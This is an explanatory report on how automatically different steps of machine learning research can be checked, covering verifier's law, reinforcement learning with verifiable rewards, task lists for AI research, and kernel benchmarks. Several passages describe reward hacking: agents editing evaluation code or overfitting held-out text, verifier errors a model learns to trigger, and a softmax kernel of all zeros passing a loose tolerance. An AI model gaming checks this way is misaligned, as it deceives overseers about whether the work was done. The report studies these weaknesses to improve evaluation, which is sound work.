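# Which steps of machine learning research can be checked automatically

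## What does it mean for a research step to be automatically checkable?

Machine learning research is the search for better ways to build programs that learn from data. It includes writing code and making it faster, running training experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to study next. Some steps produce output that a program can score. A timer can show whether new code runs faster than the old code, and a proof checker can confirm that each line of a mathematical proof follows from the lines before it. The output of other steps can only be judged by an expert, sometimes only after months.

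An automatic check is a procedure that scores a piece of work without a human judging that piece, though humans usually designed the procedure and may have spent weeks on it. A verifier is an automatic check that runs or proves something, such as a test suite, a timer or a proof checker. A model judge is a language model that grades work, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Whether a step can be checked automatically matters more now that AI systems do parts of the research themselves. If a program can score the attempts, a system can make a hundred of them overnight, and its developers can use the scores to train its successor. Progress is slower when an expert has to read each attempt, because it is limited by how many the expert can read in a working day.

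### A small project from idea to next decision

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a research project small enough to follow from end to end. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands in a loop, receives the code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improves. The agent can run about 100 experiments in one night.

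A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions, and the loss measures how bad the predictions still are. Karpathy's project expresses loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's help, so lower is better. It measures loss on held-out data, text not used in training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorizing it.

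*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a run of this setup on a Mac mini, and one of the changes tested there illustrates all the steps of a project. The idea was to halve the model's depth, its number of layers. Coding it meant changing a setting. The training run took five minutes, and the measured loss was about 0.35 bits per byte lower than before the change, about nine times the typical variation between runs of the same recipe.

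The result then has to be interpreted. The unchanged recipe got through only 20 training steps before time ran out, while recipes with half the depth, half the batch (the amount of text per step) or both got through 38 to 133. The smaller model may therefore have won because it fitted more steps into five minutes, in which case the result says little about which model would be better after a week of training. The researcher could next try a still shallower model, repeat the comparison with longer runs or drop the matter. A program checked that the code ran and measured how well the model predicted, but a person has to judge what the result means and what to do next.

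Research groups compare methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on three training tasks for 1,197 trials, and no human chose or repaired a trial after launch. On one task, the agents raised a benchmark score called CORE from 0.1618 to 0.2244. They did this by combining known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

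### Why checking can be easier than producing

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, an introductory example in Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any verifier can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between checking and solving is the computation the search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is essentially whether that search can always be avoided.

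People can also make a result easier to check by preparing in advance. Checking whether a stranger's program is correct by reading it is tedious, and Wei notes that it can take as long as writing the program. Once someone has written a good test suite, a set of inputs with known right outputs, the same check takes seconds.

A research agenda, by contrast, is easier to write than to check. In an afternoon, a researcher can write a page proposing that a laboratory spend three years on some question. Checking the proposal would require knowing what those three years will produce and what the laboratory would have found had it worked on something else. Wei's own example of this asymmetry is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population.

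*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general account of when checking an answer becomes harder than producing one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check an answer by solving it and comparing. As the number of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier, but checking may not, because the checker still has to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For research agendas, the number of acceptable answers is very large and the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear.

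Most of the evidence suggests that when a problem has a definite answer, as a sudoku does, language models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and all three judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. Some of that margin may be due to chance, since a yes-or-no verdict can be right by guessing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites other work in which models generate better than they verify.

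Writing a check is a different task from running one, and models are worse at it than the sudoku example would suggest. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks. A verifier has to accept every valid solution, not just the one a solver needs to find, and reject the rest. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. One verifier for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up that the task allowed.

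### Verifier's law

Wei draws a prediction from the asymmetry and calls it verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
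3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, beyond pass and fail.

"Law" is a strong word for this, because it claims a proportion although verifiability has no unit, and any failure can be excused by saying the task was not "possible to solve". Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains very few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

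The mechanism is more persuasive than the track record. A neural network learns through many small corrections, and a fast, reliable check supplies many informative ones. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy reaches nearly the same view from three conditions: one can start the task afresh, make many attempts and reward each attempt automatically. Without such a reward, models have to improve at a task through weaker means, such as imitating people or generalizing from other training. Wei's list does not include the fresh start, which matters for research because a laboratory cannot get back the year it spent on a question.

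### How a check becomes training

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. For language models, the reward long came mainly from a reward model, a second network that had learned from human ratings which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

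The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers, say eight. The verifier compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program against tests, and returns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each passing answer and −0.6 for each failing one. Training raises the probability of the passing answers and lowers that of the rest. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so even a perfect verifier doesn't help on problems the model never solves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that rewards from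 a verifier are less noisy than human preferences, but can be rare and usually capture a narrow notion of quality.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. Training compares answers within a group, so only the difference counts:

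$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On a set of competition mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. Such errors mostly slow learning down if they are random, but errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage than their frequency suggests.

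### Six criteria

Wei's "low noise" condition covers both random scatter in a score and a steady mismatch between the score and what one wanted. Repeating a measurement averages out the scatter but doesn't reduce the mismatch. Wei's list also doesn't address what happens when a system is optimized heavily to raise its score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) does, defining a good verifier as one that is sound, needs few resources to run and is robust under optimization. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model developer likewise asks that verifiers match the task description, cover it fully and resist reward hacking, the practice of scoring well without doing the task.

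Put together, these lists yield six criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Nearest condition in Wei's list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Would competent people agree on which results are good? | Agreement on good solutions |
| Verification latency | How long after the work is finished does one learn whether it was good? | Checking in seconds |
| Cost per check | What does one more check take in computing, money or expert time? | Many checks at once |
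| Noise | How much does the score vary when one repeats the check on the same work? | Tight correlation (in part) |
| Fidelity | How closely does passing the check track the purpose of the work? | Tight correlation (in part) |
| Resistance to gaming | Can a system score well without achieving that purpose? | None |

Wei's fifth condition, ranking by degree, drops out because averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score anyway, as Wei points out.

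Karpathy's five-minute training run is an easy case, but even it does not fully meet all six criteria. The standard is clear, since lower loss on the same held-out text is better, and bits per byte allow a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. By contrast, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that no deterministic verifier can be fully accurate when people disagree about the right answer. Latency is five minutes plus start-up time, and the compute required is five minutes on a single AI chip.

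Noise needs more care. In the Mac mini runs, repeats of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, although those runs were very short and varied only the model's random starting point. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) ran a team of agents on the same task with a much faster chip. Starting from an already tuned recipe, the agents accepted seven improvements that together lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. One lucky run could produce gains that small, so when a change's gain fell within the measured noise band, the system repeated the run from a second random start before accepting the change. Even so, one of the seven was a recalibration of the starting recipe against the noise floor, which sounds more like bookkeeping than an improvement.

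The weakness of a five-minute training run is that it is a proxy, a quicker measurement used in place of the one that matters. According to Karpathy, an advantage of the fixed time budget is that the loop finds the best model a given machine can train in that time, and the drawback is that results from different machines are not comparable. Findings from short runs can partly carry over to larger models. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. How much is lost by using an imperfect proxy depends on its correlation with the real goal. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, picking the best of 4,096 candidates with a proxy that correlated 0.5 with true quality captured 50.2% of the gain that a perfect check would have brought.

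To prevent gaming, Karpathy instructs the agent not to edit the file that holds the evaluation code. Ning and colleagues went further and kept all scoring outside the code that agents could edit. In a task about training speed, for example, a separate script did the timing. Even with these protections, the agents' choices gradually fit the held-out text, because the agents test against it hundreds of times and keep whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the score as a development target, and a firm claim about the final model would need fresh data.

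### From proof checkers to a model's opinion of itself

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves. It ranks the available signals by how trustworthy they are.

Formal verifiers such as proof checkers rank highest, since they accept a proof only if it is valid. Next is execution feedback, which comes from tests, compilers, benchmarks and five-minute training runs. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Model judges rank lower because their competence limits them and a system can learn to produce output they rate highly. A model's assessment of its own work, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, ranks lowest. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models criticized and revised their own output for ten rounds with no outside information.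 The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round restored progress.

According to the survey, the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement rely on signals near the top. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) uses a finer scale of eight tiers, with physical instruments and simulators just below executable tests and a model's own judgment again last. Human experts rank sixth, below proxy rewards, because the scale ranks checks by soundness and resistance to gaming by the system under test. A persuasive system can mislead an expert but cannot make a proof checker accept an invalid proof. Experts are still needed, because they are the only check available for many research questions.

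Both orderings reflect fidelity and gaming and hardly account for latency or cost, so a physical experiment can rank high and still take half a year. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a particular check is reliable. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Gupta and Joshi found that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. For example, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers that were written in a different form.

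The ordering does not cover the choice of target. Chen and colleagues point out that it ranks signals for a given target, which somebody has to choose first.

### Checkable, doable, important

Whether a program can check a research step is a separate question from whether AI can do it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of people working with AI that treats novelty and verifiability as separate dimensions. For example, AI readily produces a standard report, but a person has to read it because no program can check whether it is right. If a new algorithm has a full test suite, a program can check attempts at it from the start, but AI may still take years to find one that works because the tests can detect a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

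Problems that are about equally easy to check can differ greatly in importance. Wei's example of a perfectly checkable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve system has worked on this problem, but little depends on the answer. Using the same kind of automatic scoring, AlphaEvolve also found faster kernels for matrix multiplication, and Google put them into its infrastructure. These kernels are small chip programs that do much of the arithmetic in AI. Chen and colleagues cite a worry that measurable problems will displace important ones when AI systems choose what to work on. For example, a laboratory with an excellent five-minute loop could spend a year perfecting models that train in five minutes.

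How much a step matters also depends on the other steps in the project. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If the checkable steps take half of a project's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the project finishes twice as fast, and all the remaining time goes to steps that can't be checked automatically.

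## How have researchers divided AI research into tasks, and how do they rate them?

Measuring how much of a project consists of checkable steps requires a list of all its steps. Several groups have made such lists, mostly to forecast when AI will be able to do AI research without people. They rate how easily AI could do each task, or how much of it AI already does. Most only briefly discuss whether a program could check the output.

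### Eight researchers describe their work

David Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a report for the research group Epoch AI, is based on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. The others worked on improving models after their main training, on new architectures and algorithms, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

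The people Owen interviewed described research as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Owen divides the loop into eight tasks and uses the interviews to rate how easily AI could take over each one.

| Stage | Task | Example | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment plan | Unclear |
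| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Coding a first version of a new architecture | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making existing code use less time or memory | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error and fixing its cause | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training | Allocating chips and submitting jobs | Unclear |
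| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Reading logs and resolving cluster errors | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Analyzing results | Deciding whether the results confirm a hypothesis | Harder |

The loop can contain smaller loops. A researcher who hits a bug while testing a new architecture has to guess the cause and design an experiment to test the guess.

Six of the eight stressed that much depends on planning, though it seems to take little time. Coding and debugging take far longer. AI could therefore save a researcher many hours without making the decisions that determine whether the project was worth doing.

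All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to center on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed on how far it would go. Two expected AI agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which they said could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants that would fully take over few tasks. The remaining two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Progress in coding has so far been closer to the more optimistic forecasts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

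Checking came up in the interviews mainly in connection with reliability. The four participants who discussed it all pointed out that somebody has to inspect an unreliable AI's work, which may take so long that it cancels the benefit. Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), quotes one of them on an agent testing a method from a paper. If the agent's code doesn't compile and it reports failure, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Ease of verification is given as a reason for only one of the eight ratings in the table, the one for debugging.

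Owen's sample of eight people shows that researchers disagree, but it is too small to estimate how common each view is. For example, six of the eight predicted that AI able to solve two sample engineering tasks would automate a significant part of AI research. Owen recruited participants partly through professional connections, but even in a random sample, this result would be compatible with about 35% to 97% of researchers holding that view.

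### What stays slow when thinking is cheap

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, supposes that AI can already do all the tasks. In March 2024, Forethought presented a scenario to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Every employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. Computing power for experiments keeps growing only at its recent rate.

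The interviewees estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit, which affects checking research as much as doing it. Nine hundred times as much thinking would produce many ideas for better training methods, but someone would still have to train models to find out which ones work.

Small experiments would speed up the most, because most of the work in them is coding. One researcher warned that their results don't always carry over to large models, since some techniques work only at that scale. For instance, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

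The five disagreed about how much better AI could be at choosing experiments. One said many people are already good at it, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments account for most of the value, so better selection could help a lot.

They also found that "bug" needed a definition. Narrowly, it means a coding error. More broadly, it also covers an experiment built on a confused question, when the researcher notices the confusion only after seeing the results. One interviewee expected a significant gain if every experiment avoided subtle bugs of this second kind. A test suite can catch coding errors, but a correctly coded experiment will pass even if it addresses the wrong question.

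Forethought found all five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their speed-up estimates are guesses about a hypothetical company. The point about experiments depends less on that scenario, because one interviewee described a backlog of experiments already waiting for computing power.

### A list modeled on a database of occupations

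A list of eight tasks is coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho (June 2026), proposes a finer one. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and skills, and economists often use it to study automation. The O\*NET occupation closest to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

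The proposal is a response to forecasters who tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. With a full task list, they could see which parts of a researcher's job a rising benchmark score covers and which it leaves out.

The list has more than sixty tasks, which its authors compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a reference entry on the proposal, gives the list's six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The authors split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make such decisions.

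The Run category shows how the levels fit together. Its inputs might be a benchmark and the software needed to run it, and its output would be a set of final results. It has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the models that serve users stable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting a run back on course. Each subcategory is divided into individual tasks, and the authors rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it.

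| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with look-ups or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output |
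| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

At a rating of 0, an engineer would watch a training run without AI. At 2, AI might summarize the logs and point out a suspicious jump in the loss, and the engineer would decide what to do. At 5, AI would notice the jump, return the run to an earlier saved state and resume training without human involvement.

This scale includes human review but doesn't distinguish the reasons review might stop. A task could reach 5 because a program reliably catches mistakes, or because a company has stopped looking for them. A task can also rate low despite having an excellent check, as with a theorem that AI cannot yet prove.

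The authors call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest replacing them with better measurements, such as internal benchmarks. Their proposal appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. Epoch has since tried something closer to measurement by testing AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an average score of 65% for the leading models.

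### Stages of autonomy

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen of them described much the same path: AI tools first make researchers faster, then AI handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally AI runs complete research cycles by itself. This scheme describes stages of automation without dividing research into tasks. Its stages, like those in the upper part of Epoch's scale, differ in how much people supervise.

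Treating research as a whole makes most sense if skill at one part carries over to the others. One participant from a leading company thought it does, and expected a model that is really good at coding to be nearly capable of machine learning research. One of Owen's participants was much more doubtful. This participant argued that people doing new research learn which decisions went into an experiment by writing the code themselves, and that they need to know those decisions when something goes wrong.

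In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same 25 interviews, Field (2026) argues that AI will improve faster at AI research than in other fields, partly because developers can check code automatically: "it runs or it doesn't." But the essay points out that no answer key shows in advance which scientific hypotheses will prove promising. AI research involves both code and hypotheses, so the argument from verifiable code covers only part of it. Even code that runs can be wrong, since a training program can run to the end and train the model on the wrong data.

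The interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs more than further scaling to do the hard-to-check part of research. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected scaling to produce AI that matches the labor of human AI researchers. Skeptics more often thought this would take a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or taste.

Field and colleagues' sample is larger than Owen's but no more random. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. They looked for people who had written papers on self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related subjects, so the sample favors people who already thought the subject was worth their time. Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the study's charts, so some of the counts also depend on how AI classified the interviews.

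### A study that scores verification

Only one of these studies gives verification a score of its own. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, cover the whole US economy, using 17,951 tasks from O\*NET. They ask how feasible it would be to train a language model on each task by reinforcement learning. A language model does the scoring. It first gives zero to any task that requires a body, such as washing dishes, which removes 44% of the tasks. It then scores the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

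- how one can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how much the task varies from one instance to the next
- how many decisions depend on earlier ones
- how often and how specifically feedback arrives
- whether software can operate the necessary tools directly
- whether the work leaves a concrete product to grade

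Verification is scored from 1, meaning that only rare experts can judge the work, they disagree, and there is nothing to inspect, to 10, meaning that a program can check the work completely. Digital tasks averaged 5.2, lower than on every other dimension except variability.

The final index rescales the average of the eight scores, $\bar{S}$, to run from 0 to 100:

$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

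Weighting all the scores equally can hide the verification score. A task that scores 9 for verification and 5 on everything else averages 5.5 and has an index of 50. A task that scores 2 for verification and 6 on everything else has the same average and index, although a program could check the first task far better.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. The older index measures whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, which is close to measuring how far AI can automate the task. Across all occupations, the two indices have a correlation of 0.91, but much of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the correlation dropped to 0.38, and with a version of the older index based on human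 ratings it was slightly negative. The occupations that score high on the older index and low on the new one are mostly in research, engineering and writing, and include physicists and editors. In these jobs a language model saves time, but its output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

This is fairly good evidence that being easy to speed up with AI and being easy to train by reinforcement learning are different properties of a task. It is weaker evidence about verification, which is only one of the eight dimensions. The eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 69% of their variation. The tasks themselves may follow this pattern, or the scoring model's overall impression of each task may have influenced every score. Repeating the exercise with two other models gave nearly the same ranking of occupations, but models can share a bias.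 Under the scoring instructions, model judges and methods plausible within five years counted as ways to verify a task, so a high verification score doesn't necessarily mean that a suitable check exists today.

The study that scores verification uses O\*NET's broad tasks, and Epoch rates its fine-grained tasks only for automation, so neither scores verification for the detailed tasks in machine learning research. O\*NET also omits some of the work people do. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper that found 79 missing tasks by interviewing workers in just six occupations.

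### Four tasks under both ratings

Owen's tasks are specific enough to compare the two properties directly. The last column below is a rough judgment based on how quickly, cheaply and faithfully a program could score the work.

| Task | Owen's automation rating | How well a program can check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Easier | Well, if the error recurs on demand |
| Analyzing results | Harder | Poorly |
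| Performance engineering | Unclear | Well, for speed and memory |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Well for crashes, poorly for missed problems |

For debugging, the ratings agree because being easy to check helps make the task easy to hand over. The engineer reruns the program and sees whether the error is gone. The ratings no longer agree for silent bugs, where code raises no error but gives mathematically wrong results. One of Owen's participants described such bugs and thought help with them would be far more useful.

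According to Owen, analyzing results takes deep reasoning in new situations and has to be very reliable. A program can check whether one model beat another by more than the noise, but not whether the researcher's explanation of the difference is right.

In 2024, Owen's participants doubted that performance engineering would be easy to automate. One had reverse-engineered the design of AI chips to write faster code for them, and such knowledge rarely appears in the text that models learn from. But performance engineering is easy to check because the goal is usually a number, such as running time, which a timer can measure whether the programmer understood the chip or tried ten thousand variants. AlphaEvolve found faster kernels by searching through variants, so in this case ease of checking was a better guide to whether the work could be automated than the participants' doubts.

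The difference is reversed for monitoring. Owen rates it as easier to automate because it is often repetitive, and a program can immediately detect that a run has crashed. But if an AI monitor detects a slight instability and doesn't intervene, and the finished model turns out a little worse than expected, finding out whether intervening would have helped could require repeating the whole run. Chan and colleagues note that people monitor large runs using rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and that there is little data on how well AI can help.

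Ratings of how well AI can do a task also go out of date sooner than ratings of how easily the result can be checked. One of Owen's participants doubted that AI could design good chip code because GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow, an objection that applies to one generation of models. A timer can measure how fast the code runs whichever model wrote it.

### Mixed categories and changing work

Any such comparison depends on how the tasks are divided. Owen counts both making code faster and improving a dataset as performance engineering. A timer can show whether code is faster, but checking whether a dataset is better requires training a model on it and deciding what the model should be good at. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which builds on Owen's workflow, divides it into two parts, engineering and non-engineering. Crashes and silent bugs then both count as engineering, although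 a program can easily detect only the crashes.

Epoch's finer list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it splits tasks by when they are likely to be automated. If AI is likely to automate two pieces of work in the same year, they can stay together as one task even if a program can check only one of them.

The lists also describe how people work now. Epoch points out that AI systems may not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo on the main findings, if they can share information in other ways. AI might also make progress by routes that look nothing like present research, which the list would miss. Karpathy's overnight loop is a small step in that direction. Its agent can try even weak ideas and judge them by the loss, whereas a researcher who can run only three experiments has to plan them carefully.

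Chan and colleagues, whose account of the research process roughly follows Owen's, suggest that researchers could spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Owen does not list this checking as a separate task among his eight.

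## How well can a machine check faster kernels and compiled code?

Kernels are the small programs that do much of AI's arithmetic on chips, and speeding them up is the standard example of research work that a program can check. A slower program for the same operation nearly always exists, so a computer can test whether the new kernel gives the same output in less time. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

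### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. Each task starts from a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. In one task, the reference program multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. A language model writes a replacement program, and the benchmark scores it in five steps.

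1. It generates five sets of random numbers in the required shape and feeds each set to both programs.
2. It compares the outputs number by number and accepts small differences.
3. It runs each program three times without timing it, as a warm-up, because the first runs can include one-off costs.
4. It times 100 further runs of each program and takes the average.
5. It divides the old time by the new one. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2.

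The second step needs a tolerance because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding up 131,072 products in a different order gives a slightly different total, so two correct kernels rarely agree exactly. The check accepts an output $\hat{y}$ in place of the reference output $y$ if

$$|y - \hat{y}| \le a + r\,|y|$$

where $a$ is a fixed allowance and $r$ an allowance that grows with the size of the answer. A common setting is 0.01 for both.

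The first step uses random inputs because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five sets of inputs were enough by also running 100 generated kernels on 100 sets. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that computed wrong values failed every time. This is decent evidence that more inputs of the same kind would add little, but it doesn't show whether other kinds would expose errors that these miss.

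### Results from 2024 to 2026

In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave a kernel task to nine human experts and to AI agents, and two of the models found solutions that ran faster than any of the experts'. On KernelBench, though, the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks with a single attempt at each.

METR's study from the same month showed how much the results depended on that single attempt. METR removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent worked on eight attempts at a time, often starting from a fast earlier one, and made up to 300 attempts per task. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached an average speedup of 1.81, compared with 1.05 for the best of the original KernelBench attempts. If every attempt was slower than the reference, METR counted the speedup as 1, since a user would keep the old code. Optimizing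 a program this way paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of running it on an Nvidia H100 chip.

METR also listed the study's limitations. The starting programs were plain PyTorch, which is much easier to improve than code that experts have already tuned. Every task ran a model on one chip with inputs of a fixed shape, and none involved training. No human attempted the same tasks. METR thought that none of the agent's kernels were as sophisticated as the best expert work, such as FlashAttention 2. The agent also could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints.

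Anthropic runs a related test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Data Science Dojo reports 69.61x for the later Claude Mythos 5 on what appears to be the same test.

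These numbers depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real training speedups. A laboratory whose training code is already well tuned could not make it 52 times faster. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code. The human figure is less informative because it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code in a week.

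Later results suggest the same. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

AI may still depend on people for the larger ideas. In the talk *Autoresearch for Kernels*, Bhakta (2026), an engineer who runs autoresearch loops, says they are good at choosing sizes and tuning parameters but bad at coming up with new approaches, such as reorganizing a calculation so that its stages overlap. This is one engineer's experience as of July 2026, and it may not hold for newer models.

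### Wrong kernels that pass

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to 393,216 numbers at a time, so the average share is about 0.0000025. A fixed error allowance of 0.01 is 4,000 times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) quotes benchmark code with a tighter allowance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, but even that is 40 times the average share. For much the same reason, METR had removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01.

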